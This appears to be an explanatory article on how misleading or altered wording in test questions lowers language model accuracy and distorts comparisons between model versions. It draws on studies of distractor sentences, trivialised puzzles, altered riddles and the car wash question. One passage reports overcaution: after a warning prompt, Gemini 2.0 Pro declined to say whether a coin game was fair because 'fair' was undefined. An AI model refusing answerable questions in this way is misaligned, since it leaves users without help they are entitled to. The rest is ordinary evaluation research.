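# Misleading Framing in Language Model Evaluations and Its Effect on Comparisons Between Model Versions

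## What misleading framing is and why a wrong answer can be ambiguous

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Researchers measure what a model can do by giving it questions whose answers they already know. Misleading framing is wording or context in such a question that makes a wrong answer more attractive without changing the right answer. A model may fail a misleadingly worded problem that it would solve if the wording were plain, so a test that uses only misleading wording can understate the model's ability. Such a test can also distort a comparison between an older and a newer model if the wording misleads one more easily than the other.

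An arithmetic problem might read, "A notebook costs 4 dollars. The shop raised its prices by 25 percent last year. Ana buys 3 notebooks today. How much does she pay?" The answer is 12 dollars, because the 4-dollar price already includes last year's increase. Removing the second sentence doesn't change the answer.

A model could answer 15 to the longer wording for different reasons, and the answer alone doesn't show which one applies. The model may lack the capability to work out the cost of a purchase, and so have combined every number in the text. It may be able to do the sum but have added 25 percent because the text included that percentage. Or it may have taken 4 dollars as the price before the rise, which the question's author did not intend, in which case 15 is the correct answer to a slightly different problem.

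More questions can narrow down the cause. If the model also fails the short wording, it probably cannot do the sum. If it gets the short wording right, it can do the sum, but misdirection and a different reading both remain possible, because deleting the sentence removed both the misleading detail and the ambiguity. The wording "A notebook costs 4 dollars today, after a 25 percent price rise last year" keeps the misleading detail but makes clear which price the author means. If the model still answers 15, the ambiguity cannot explain the error.

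Some wrong answers on real tests are best explained by a different reading of the question. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) examines how models answer practice questions on Scrum, a method for organising software projects. One question asked where a team registers its most impactful improvements. The answer key gave the Product Backlog, the list of everything the product still needs. Every model chose the backlog for the next Sprint, the team's next short work period. Scrum's rules allow a team to put improvements there, and the study calls the models' choice defensible. When all the models give the same wrong answer, the question is worth rechecking.

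Cognitive scientists have long distinguished competence (an underlying ability) from performance (what shows on a particular occasion). Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, observe that psychologists use this distinction to question both people's successes and their failures, while researchers who study language models use it almost only to discount successes. Excusing every failure is no better. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) proposes a sensible standard: a model that fails a task may still have the ability only if something else explains the failure better than a lack of the ability does. For the notebook problem, the extra wordings would supply that explanation.

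### Prompts, samples and the framing gap

The prompt is all the text a model receives before it answers, including any instructions and worked examples. A test item is a question and the answer its author counts as right. Accuracy is the share of items, or of attempts at them, that a model gets right. A model version is one release in a developer's series, and a generation is a major step in that series. OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 are two generations, and text-davinci-002 was a later version within the GPT-3 generation. A reasoning model, unlike GPT-3, has been trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers.

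Most models pick each next piece of text at random from candidates weighted by probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model always picks the most likely candidate. Repeated sampling means running one prompt many times and counting how often each answer appears.

Sampling settings alone can determine whether an item counts as a failure. In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis (2020) gave GPT-3 a story about a dining table too wide for a doorway. At temperature zero, the model continued the story with someone removing the door and sawing it in half. At a looser setting, it had someone take the table apart, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success. A model's probabilities can reveal more than its sampled answers. *Agentic Large Language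 Models* (2026) describes a model that could not answer a psychological test in the required format but may have shown the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigned to the alternative completions.

Clear framing is a version of the same problem with the misleading element removed and the answer not given away. The short notebook problem qualifies. A version that added "ignore the price rise" would not, because it tells the model which step to skip. The framing gap compares the two framings for the same model and the same problems:

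framing gap = accuracy under clear framing − accuracy under misleading framing

A model that solves 90 of 100 problems under clear framing and 60 of the same 100 under misleading framing has a gap of 30 percentage points. The gap should be reported with both accuracies, because a model that solves 95 under both framings has the same gap of zero as one that solves 20 under both. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a single accuracy figure mixes language understanding, memorisation, shortcuts and genuine reasoning. The framing gap measures only how much a particular kind of wording lowered accuracy, so it does not separate these factors.

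### Misdirection, rewording and difficulty

Some changes of wording are not misleading. "Ana purchases three notebooks at 4 dollars apiece" does not steer a model toward any particular wrong answer. A model that gets it wrong because of the new wording is unstable, but there is no particular reason to expect its errors to cluster on 15. Misleading framing does cause errors to cluster, and an evaluator can check for this by looking at which wrong answers a model gives as well as how many.

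Misleading framing also differs from making a problem harder, which changes the work needed to solve it. If Ana returns one notebook for an 80 percent refund, the solution takes more steps, and lower accuracy on such items would reflect difficulty with multi-step arithmetic. The boundary is not perfectly sharp, since an added sentence also makes a text longer, but the test is whether the right answer and the steps that lead to it stay the same.

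*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found that models were almost perfect on well-known probability problems in their usual form but did markedly worse when the researchers told the same problems through a different story. The models may have done worse because the new story removed text they recognised, without anything pulling them towards a wrong answer. The researchers also tried misleading suggestions, which do pull towards a wrong answer, and even models with strong baseline scores lost accuracy.

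Misdirection takes four main forms. A familiar puzzle with a changed detail prompts the well-known solution, as when a river-crossing riddle includes a boat big enough for everyone and a model still plans several trips. A salient cue can outweigh an unstated condition. For example, a model told that the car wash is only 50 metres away may recommend walking, although the car has to be there too. A false premise is an untrue or meaningless assumption that the question treats as given, such as a date for an event that never happened. An irrelevant addition or wrong hint adds something the solution does not need, such as last year's price rise or a user's remark that the answer is surely 15.

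### Distracting sentences in reading tests

Irrelevant additions have the longest experimental record of the four. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) used a test in which a program answers a question about a Wikipedia paragraph by picking out a few of its words. Jia and Liang added a sentence to the end of the paragraph and left the question unchanged. One example used a paragraph about John Elway winning Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question asked for the quarterback who was 38 in that game. A leading system answered correctly, but it changed its answer to Jeff Dean after they added a sentence about a quarterback of that name who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV".

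Their main method built such sentences by rule. It replaced the question's nouns and adjectives with opposites, swapped its names and numbers for similar ones, and combined the altered question with a fake answer of the right type to form a statement. A question about which ABC division handles domestic television distribution became "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Paid workers fixed the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the correct answer. Across sixteen published systems, the average F1 score fell from 75.4 to 36.4 out of 100. F1 measures the word overlap between the given answer and the correct one.

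Jia and Liang required that a person would still judge the original answer correct despite the added sentence, and they tested people as well. Human scores fell from 92.6 to 79.5, but part of that drop came from the method. It tried up to five added sentences per question and kept whichever produced the worst answer, so ordinary human mistakes accumulated. With a single sentence chosen at random, people scored 89.2. The four systems they studied most closely averaged 75.7 on the original paragraphs, about 43 with a random added sentence and 31.3 with the worst one. Adversarial selection, or picking the most damaging sentence, therefore accounted for roughly 12 of the 44 points lost, and distraction from a randomly chosen sentence accounted for the rest.

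They called the weakness overstability, meaning that a system fails to distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that merely shares words with it. The opposite weakness, oversensitivity, is changing an answer when the meaning has not changed, and harmless rewording exposes it.

### The dispute over GPT-3

The systems in that experiment did one job, but GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, would continue any text. A user who wanted answers had to make that clear in the prompt. Kevin Lacker (2020), in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, used OpenAI's default prompt, which consisted of five ordinary factual questions with their answers. Lacker then asked how many eyes the sun has, and GPT-3 answered that it has one. When asked how many rainbows it takes to jump from Hawaii to seventeen, GPT-3 answered two. Lacker noted that the prompt contained no example of a nonsense question,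 and linked to prompts by Nick Cammarata of OpenAI and the essayist Gwern that handled nonsense or uncertainty better.

Cammarata's prompt told the model to answer normal questions and to reply "yo be real" to nonsense. Arram Sabeti (2020), in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, added more examples to the prompt, and GPT-3 correctly identified 14 of 15 nonsense questions and 29 of 36 sensible ones. The prompt caused one early mistake. GPT-3 treated a question about how a hard drive works as nonsense, and Sabeti noticed that both examples in the prompt that began with "How" were nonsense. Adding two sensible "How" questions fixed the mistake. Sabeti concluded that a tester can prove that GPT-3 has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one, since a slightly different prompt might produce much better results.

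The clearest pair of prompts comes from the critics Marcus and Davis (2020), in their MIT Technology Review article *GPT-3, Bloviator*. In one, GPT-3 had to continue a story in which you pour yourself a glass of cranberry juice and absent-mindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. It looks okay, and you have a bad cold and can't smell anything. You are very thirsty, so you drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In the other prompt, the same story came after an explanation that some actions have serious consequences while others are fine, and an instruction to say whether each mixture was dangerous. Given two options, GPT-3 chose "safe".

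Marcus and Davis anticipated that defenders would say GPT-3 had the knowledge but was confused by the wording. They replied that nobody can know in advance which wording will work, and that a system that needs the right one has only a dim sense of what its words mean. This is a strong argument about reliability, because a person who asks about a drink does not already know the answer and so cannot keep rewording the question until the correct reply appears.

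The pair of prompts settles less about the model's capability than either side wanted. The sniffing, the cold and the thirst all belong to a story about poisoning, and death is a plausible way to continue such a story whatever is in the glass. The complete list of tests that Marcus and Davis published supports this. At temperature zero, the same story ended in hospital with bleach, suntan lotion or lubricant, and in death with grape juice, so the ending depended more on the story than on the ingredient. But the longer prompt isn't strictly a clear framing either, because it keeps all the ominous details and offers only two options, which gives a guess an even chance of being right. "Safe" for grape juice would be much stronger evidence if the model also answered "dangerous" for bleach under the same prompt.

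The list of 157 tests cannot be used to estimate a failure rate, because Marcus and Davis first tried their questions on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3 and dropped those it answered reasonably. They called the totals of 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers "essentially meaningless".

Some of the disputed items were open to more than one reading. Marcus had given GPT-2 the words "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" and counted "Spanish" as an error. Scott Alexander (2022), in *My Bet*, also got "Spanish" from a newer version of GPT-3, but defended the answer, arguing that Americans writing in English do not tell one another that they are fluent in English. When Alexander asked for the likely first language of someone who grew up in Trenton, the model answered English.

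Hofstadter (2022) renewed the argument over nonsense questions in *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, an essay in The Economist. He reported that GPT-3 had given a date for the second time the Golden Gate Bridge was moved across Egypt, and called such answers "cluelessly clueless". *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* (2022), a forum post by the user rictic, reused the "yo be real" instruction and found that GPT-3 could then reliably tell Hofstadter's questions from sensible ones.

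One commenter objected that the instruction was partly responsible for the result. Nonsense questions are rare in ordinary text, so a model needs strong evidence before it treats a question as nonsense, but much less if the prompt tells it to expect nonsense. Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was separating common questions from unusual ones, and tested this with a prompt that also allowed "I don't know". When Davis asked whether any Dutch landscape paintings hang within a mile of a hot dog stand, an odd but meaningful question, GPT-3 answered "yo be real". On a very small sample, Davis judged the model better than chance but "certainly not reliable". Later comments under rictic's post reported that ChatGPT, a newer OpenAI system, got Hofstadter's examples right without a special prompt.

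## Familiar puzzles with a changed detail

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. If the five people are already dead, the dilemma disappears, because diverting the trolley would kill someone and save nobody. *Misguided Attention* (cpldcpu, 2024), hosted on the code-sharing site GitHub, collects altered problems of this kind because many language models answer the famous version instead of the one in the prompt.

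The usual explanation is memorisation. Famous puzzles appear many times in a model's training text, often followed by their solutions. An altered version shares nearly all its words with the original, so the most likely continuation is the start of the familiar solution. Once the model has written that start, the rest of the solution becomes more likely too. The model then either doesn't mention the changed detail or interprets it in a way that fits the old solution. cpldcpu compares this with the Einstellung effect in psychology, in which people who recognise a familiar pattern apply a learned routine even where it does not work.

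An altered prompt can resemble the original puzzle only loosely. In the classic river-crossing puzzle, a farmer has to ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river without leaving the wrong pair alone. One altered prompt makes the cabbage an undercover detective and the wolf and goat business partners, and asks how the farmer can help the detective gather evidence. Many models still included a river crossing in their answers. In another prompt, a man and a sheep have a boat that holds them both, and some replies included precautions against the man eating the sheep. The notes beside these prompts give impressions rather than counts, so the explanation needs controlled tests.

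### One puzzle in three wordings

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compares well-known puzzles with versions made trivial by a small edit. One of the puzzles begins with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons on an island. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The question is whether they can all end up the same colour.

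The chameleons can't all become one colour. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by one and raises the third by two, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by three. If every chameleon were one colour, the other two counts would both be zero, so those two counts must have started a multiple of three apart. But the starting counts of 13, 15 and 17 differ by two, two and four.

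Malek and colleagues then changed 13 to 15. With 15 purple and 15 yellow chameleons, each purple one can meet a yellow one, and all of them turn maroon. The answer is now yes, and nobody needs to think about multiples of three to see it. The researchers call a trivialised version like this an unpuzzle.

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro nevertheless worked through remainders after division by three, made several mistakes and answered no. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 answered yes, but also used the original puzzle's method. It showed that the remainders don't rule out an all-maroon ending and took this as proof that the chameleons can reach one. It never mentioned the simple pairing. Anyone marking only the final answer would count this as a success and miss how much o1 relied on the old solution.

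A third wording replaces the chameleons with 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans. When fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third team. The Spurs and Arsenal fans can pair off, which leaves 111 Chelsea fans. The logic is the same as in the unpuzzle, but most of the familiar text is gone. If a model regularly fails an unpuzzle but solves the reworded version, the most likely cause of the failure is the unpuzzle's resemblance to the original puzzle.

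### Ninety-seven trivialised puzzles

The full set contains 97 puzzles and their trivialised versions. In another example, 100 people walk past 100 closed lockers. The first opens every locker, the second closes every second one, the third changes every third one, and so on. At the end, 10 lockers are open. The trivialised version stops after the second person, which leaves 50 lockers open. A Gemini model answered 10 to both versions.

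Four people marked the answers by hand. They also looked for material that a model had wrongly carried over from the original puzzle or its solution, labelled "contamination" in the table below. The last column gives the number of wrong answers whose reasoning was almost entirely the original solution. The accuracies and counts come from Malek and colleagues, and the drop is the first accuracy minus the second.

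| Model | Original puzzles (%) | Trivialised puzzles (%) | Drop (points) | Contaminated solutions (of 97) | Wrong near-copies of the original solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4 | 17.5 | 61.9 | 80 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 | 55.7 | 76 | 31 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.4 | 38.1 | 40.3 | 59 | 36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.9 | 27.8 | 36.1 | 63 | 26 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.0 | 34.0 | 34.0 | 56 | 25 |
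| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 | 30.9 | 34 | 20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 48.5 | 28.8 | 41 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6 | 59.8 | 27.8 | no count | no count |
| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 | 26.9 | 38 | 22 |
| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 | 13.4 | no count | no count |

Every model did worse on the easy versions, with drops ranging from 13.4 points for o3 to 61.9 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The paper's text gives a range of 9.1 to 54 points, which does not match its table. DeepSeek-R1 and o3 have no contamination count because they often gave only a final answer, although their wrong answers usually matched the original puzzle's answer.

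Most of the wrong solutions were contaminated with material from the original puzzle. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 80 unpuzzles wrong, and 73 of those solutions were contaminated. Among the eight models for which contamination was counted, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest share of contaminated errors, at 51 of 70. Some contaminated solutions still reached the right answer, including o1's chameleon solution and 13 of GPT-4o's.

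The accuracies need more caution because the unpuzzles were selected adversarially. Malek and colleagues told the people writing them to check that large models still gave the old solution or the old answer, and to try another edit if they didn't. A score of 17.5% therefore does not mean that Gemini 1.5 Pro would fail four in five altered puzzles of any kind. The selection also makes the table a risky basis for ranking model versions. It affects the contamination counts less, because they describe how the models went wrong rather than how often.

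An original puzzle and its unpuzzle are different problems with different solutions, so the drop in the table isn't a framing gap either. The comparison shows only that a model can solve a harder problem and then fail an easier one that looks like it.

### How models explain the change away

Some replies ignore the changed detail, and others mention it but still give the old answer. In one unpuzzle, four people and their supplies have to cross a river in a boat that carries 300 kilograms, instead of 100 as in the original. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated the load as 290 kilograms and noted that this was within the limit. It then wrote that they couldn't all cross at once because the boat could carry only 300 kilograms, and planned five crossings.

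In a familiar riddle, there are two ducks in front of a duck, two ducks behind a duck and one duck in the middle, and the answer is three. The altered version places two ducks in front of a chicken, two behind it and one to its left, which makes five ducks. o1 answered three, explaining that the chicken was really one of the ducks, nicknamed "Chicken".

o1 also failed a version of the Linda problem, which psychologists use to show that people misjudge probabilities. The original describes a politically active woman and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The first must be at least as likely, because it includes the second. The unpuzzle states that Linda is active in the feminist movement and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in that movement. o1 set out the two options of what it called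 the classic form and answered "bank teller".

### The same logic in new words

Malek and colleagues reworded 64 of the unpuzzles, as in the example about football fans. The answers to these 64 are numbers or simple categories. The reworded versions keep the logic but remove most of the resemblance to the famous text, so they serve as the clear framing. The last column below gives the framing gap.

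| Model | Original (%) | Unpuzzle (%) | Reworded unpuzzle (%) | Framing gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67 | 53 | 70 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66 | 36 | 48 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 | 11 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52 | 41 | 50 | 9 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 | 9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67 | 55 | 63 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 | 6 |
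| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 | 5 |

All nine models did better on the reworded items, by about 11 points on average. This is good evidence that familiar wording lowers accuracy, but the way the items were selected probably exaggerates the gap. The researchers kept the unpuzzles because large models had failed them, but kept a reworded item only if the model that wrote it could also solve it. Small gaps also depend on very few answers, since 5 points on 64 items is about three.

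The rewording may also understate the effect of memory. A puzzle about fans who switch teams in pairs still has the structure of the chameleon puzzle, and a model could recognise it. Even o3 missed a fifth of the reworded questions, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking missed about half, although the answers are obvious. Memory of the original puzzles could still be causing some of these failures, or the models may be worse at easy reasoning than the label "trivial" implies.

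### Riddles without the trick

A more recent experiment, *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026), measured memorisation directly by taking 30 riddles from the internet and changing a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, as expected after a one-night stay.

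They gave all 60 items to nine models, ten times each, and six items each to 100 people. The two groups had opposite difficulties:

| | Genuine riddles (%) | Altered riddles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, average | 84.9 | 50.7 |
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 |

On altered riddles, 90.8% of the models' errors came from looking for a trick that wasn't there. People more often made the reverse mistake and took a genuine riddle literally. This difference is partly due to experience, because the researchers excluded answers from anyone who already knew the riddle, while the models had probably seen many of the riddles during training. The comparison also depends on which alternative answers count as correct, although the models' scores drop under both a strict and a lenient answer key.

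To find out which riddles a model had memorised, Fascendini and colleagues gave it the first 40% of each riddle's words and asked it to continue the text exactly. They scored how closely the continuation matched the original. All nine models gave an almost word-for-word continuation of the riddle about something that speaks without a mouth and hears without ears. For some of the other riddles, no model could do this.

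Memorising a riddle made a model more likely to solve the original but less likely to solve the altered version. The analysis accounted for differences in overall model ability and riddle difficulty. An increase of one standard deviation in the match score multiplied the odds of solving the original by 1.43 and the odds of solving the altered version by 0.76. With that increase, a model that would otherwise solve an altered riddle half the time would solve it about 43% of the time. A riddle that was just easy to understand should have been easier in both versions, so the opposite effects are the best evidence here that memorisation itself makes altered riddles harder to solve.

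Memorizing a riddle does not make the error inevitable, though. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost word for word, the highest share of any model, and both were nearly perfect on the originals. On the altered riddles, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 34.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.0%. The two models evidently differ in how readily they give the memorized answer when the question has changed.

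The experiment's main limitation is that no model used extended reasoning. The prompt asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation, so the scores measure how often models give the familiar riddle's answer when they respond quickly. The same models may do considerably better with time to check their answers.

Earlier results suggest that reasoning helps but doesn't remove the problem. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. The leading models were almost perfect on the originals. On the variants, o3 got 59.7% right and Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, while GPT-4o, which does not reason at length, got 29.5%. The 30-point difference between o3 and GPT-4o can't be attributed to reasoning alone, because the models also differ in other ways.

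In one failure, a model applied the explanation from a familiar puzzle to a changed version. In the original, a condemned man should choose the room of lions that haven't eaten for three years, because they must be dead. A variant changes this to three days, and the model still replied that the lions would be dead or too weak to be dangerous. The other rooms contain a raging fire and trained shooters, so it isn't obvious which room is safest, but the claim about the lions is wrong regardless. Fascendini and colleagues used a version of the riddle with a clearer answer, in which one of the rooms is empty.

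### Warnings and problems without a solution

If a model merely overlooks the changed detail, a warning to read carefully should help. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried several warnings on RoR-Bench, a Chinese-language test with 158 pairs of text problems. The originals are mostly children's puzzles and school exercises that leading models solve well. Each altered version changes a condition so that the problem needs a completely different solution.

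In one problem, a boat that does 15 kilometres an hour in still water travels downstream for 8 hours on a current of 3 kilometres an hour, and the model must find how long the return takes. The boat covers 18 × 8 = 144 kilometres and returns at 12 kilometres an hour, which takes 12 hours. In the altered version, the boat drifts downstream for the 8 hours. The current carries it 3 × 8 = 24 kilometres, so the return takes 2 hours, but o1 gave the original answer of 12.

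The 23 models tested scored on average 52 points lower on the altered problems than on the originals. o1 fell from 86 to 30 and DeepSeek-R1 from 86 to 23. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better with extended reasoning (25) than without it (27). Yan and colleagues conclude that models recite instead of reasoning. However, models that did better on the originals also tended to do better on the altered problems, with a correlation of about 0.72. There would be no reason to expect this if the models were only reciting.

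The first warning told the models that the problems were certainly correct and should be taken literally. Scores on the altered problems rose by only about 5 points on average, leaving them 47 points below the original level. o1 gained 11 points, and a few models got slightly worse. Adding the original problem and its solution to the warning as an example raised the scores of nine leading models by 12.5 points on average, a fairly weak effect given that the prompt put the old and new versions side by side.

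But the warning also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the unaltered problems from 82 to 44, because the model became too strict. For example, it refused to say whether a coin game was fair because the problem did not define "fair".

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tried a much longer warning, in which they told models to read the problem twice, use no memorised solutions and check the final answer against the question. Five openly available models gained 4.7 to 10.1 points, and commercial models improved by about 10%.

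Problems without a solution were the hardest. RoR-Bench has 32 of these among its altered text problems, such as which way the smoke from an electric locomotive blows on a windy day. Without a warning, no model scored above 15%. DeepSeek-R1 recognised about 3% of them as unsolvable and GPT-4.5 about 13%.

Here the prompt made a large difference to some models. With the literal-reading instruction and one example of another unsolvable problem, GPT-4.5 rose to 58%, while DeepSeek-R1 reached only 11%. GPT-4.5 could evidently recognise many impossible problems, but did not do so until the prompt suggested the possibility. The results don't show the same ability in DeepSeek-R1. Because the example indicates that unsolvable problems may appear, some of the gain could also come from models becoming more likely to call any problem impossible. Running the same prompt on solvable problems would show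 how much.

### Recall or charitable correction

A model might also notice the changed detail and treat it as a typo. A user who mistypes a famous puzzle usually wants the answer to the original, so on this view the model has understood the question and is being helpful.

One variant by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues changes a puzzle about three ants on the corners of a triangle. In the original, each ant picks a direction at random, and the chance that at least two collide is 3/4. In the variant, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction". Taken literally, this means they all walk the same way and never collide, so the intended answer is 0. One model's output explicitly interpreted the phrase as "randomly pick a direction" and then gave 3/4. The phrase is odd enough that many people would interpret it the same way, so the item is a poor test of reasoning.

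Most of the evidence that models recite memorised solutions fits equally well with the explanation that they correct the altered question back to the original. A model has to recognise the original to do either. Both explanations therefore predict that models will score higher when new wording hides the original, and that they will do worst on altered versions of riddles they have memorised.

The warnings separate the two explanations better. If a model is correcting apparent errors, a guarantee that the prompt contains none should restore most of the lost accuracy. In RoR-Bench, it restored about a tenth. The longer warning in Phantom Recall forbade "standard" interpretations unless the problem stated them, and it also brought only a modest gain. These results count against charitable correction as the main cause, although it may explain part of the loss for a model like o1, which gained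 more than most. They do not rule it out, because a model can still treat a problem as mistaken despite the guarantee. Yan and colleagues found that GPT-4o, which they used to mark the answers, disputed the altered problems even with the answer key in its prompt, until they instructed it not to.

The replies also suggest that the models weren't treating the changed details as mistakes. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had treated the boat's 300-kilogram limit as a mistake, it would have put the limit back to 100. Instead, it kept the limit at 300, found that the load was under it and then contradicted itself. o1 also kept the word "chicken" and invented a reason for it, the duck's nickname, instead of correcting it. In these replies, an old solution seems to override details that the model has already read. A reply that doesn't mention the changed detail is harder to interpret, because people often correct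 a slip without mentioning it.

If models are correcting errors, they should fail mostly on changes that look like slips. A typing error could easily turn 13 chameleons into 15, but it is unlikely to add a whole sentence. None of these studies sorted its items this way. Yan and colleagues noticed that o1 failed the boat problem when the text said "floating" or "drifting" but solved it when the text used both words. A repeated detail is less likely to be a slip, but it is also harder to miss, so the observation fits either explanation.

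A follow-up question would test this more directly. After a wrong answer, the evaluator could ask the model to state the problem's conditions as written, then tell it that the unusual one is intentional. A model that had charitably corrected the problem should be able to identify the changed detail and solve the literal version straight away. If it instead states the familiar puzzle's conditions, or repeats the old solution after the clarification, recall is the better explanation.

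## Salient cues that outweigh unstated conditions

In February 2026, a question about a car wash spread across social media. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They have to drive, because the car must be at the car wash. Li, Zhang and colleagues recount in *The Model Says Walk* (2026) that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking.

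The car wash question has no famous original, so a model that gets it wrong can't be reciting a memorised solution, as it can with an altered riddle. The prompt gives a short distance, which is a good reason to walk in most everyday questions. The habit of answering that way competes with an unstated condition, that the car has to be at the car wash. An unstated condition that any workable answer must meet is called a hidden constraint. Other examples from Li and colleagues are a nearby pharmacy that can't fill the prescription and a cheap copy shop that can't certify a document. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) calls the influence of the stated detail "salience bias".

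Answering correctly requires no specialist knowledge and only one inference, that washing the car requires bringing it. But the model has to give that inference more weight than the distance, which would be enough to decide the answer if the person were going out for coffee.

### Fifty-three models and ten thousand people

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to 53 models through Opper, a service that connects users to models from many developers. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning, with no other instructions. In a single run, 11 models chose "drive".

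Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times. Five models were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. Another 15, including GPT-5 (seven out of ten), were right on some runs, and 33 were never right.

The single run was a poor guide to how the models did over ten runs. Six of the 11 models that had passed it failed at least twice in the ten, and GLM-4.7, which had failed it, answered correctly in six. Perplexity's Sonar had passed by arguing that walking burns calories, and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. It made the same argument in the next ten runs but chose "walk" every time.

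Ten identical prompts can't establish Wunderlich's claim that the correct answer "isn't accessible" to the 33 models that never gave it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the 33, yet Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, raised its accuracy on a near-identical question from 0% to 85% with a prompt that made it set out the situation and the task first.

People did worse than the question's reputation suggests. The polling firm Rapidata gave 10,000 people the same two options, and 71.5% chose "drive". Only seven of the 53 models did better. Respondents had two buttons and little reason to stop and think, so the poll may measure people's quick answers more than what they can work out.

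Some social media users blamed the question, and IBM quotes one who called it a "stupid and unclear example". Opper's *10x run results* list the models' stated reasons in full, and a few do suggest a different reading of the question. Claude Opus 4.1 noted several times that the car would have to go to the car wash anyway, but recommended walking for a first trip to look around or pay. That would be sensible advice for someone planning such a trip, but the prompt doesn't mention one.

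Other replies fail under any interpretation of the question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggested walking to the car wash and driving the clean car home. That would require the car to be there already, and then driving it there would not be an option. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that walking would make it easy to "transport your car". Many replies discuss only distance, fuel and parking.

### How the preference changes with distance

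A one-word answer doesn't show how strongly a model favoured it. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, researchers can run the model themselves and read the probability of each possible next word. Li and colleagues did this with seven such open-weight models, five from Alibaba's Qwen series and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS series. They added "Final:" after the question and compared the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as the next word:

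s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score favours walking and a negative one favours driving. If "walk" is nine times as likely as "drive", s is about 2.2.

With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven models favoured walking in all six wordings of the question. Positive scores favour walking, and these models averaged between 2.2 and 13.8, where 13.8 means odds of about a million to one. GPT-OSS-120B was the exception, with an average of −2.4. Across this errand and two others, filling the tank at a petrol station and replacing a flat tyre at a tyre shop, the six models together got 9 of 108 prompts right, and GPT-OSS-120B got 16 of 18.

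Li and colleagues then varied the distance to the car wash in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. As a control, they asked the same models about going to a coffee shop at the same distances, since it makes sense to walk to a coffee shop when it is near and drive when it is far.

If the hidden constraint decided the answer, the car wash score would be negative at every distance. Its curve would also be roughly flat, because no distance is short enough to wash a car that is still at home. If the distance drives the answer and the constraint only adds some weight, the car wash curve should instead look like the coffee curve, but lower:

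s(car wash, d) ≈ s(coffee, d) + δ

Here d is the distance and δ is a negative number that stays about the same as d changes.

All seven models fit the second pattern better. The table gives their scores at 10 metres, the average shift over all distances, and the shortest tested distance at which each model favoured driving.

| Model | Coffee, 10 m | Car wash, 10 m | Average shift | Drives for coffee from | Drives to car wash from |
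|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | −7.1 | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 500 m | 10 m |

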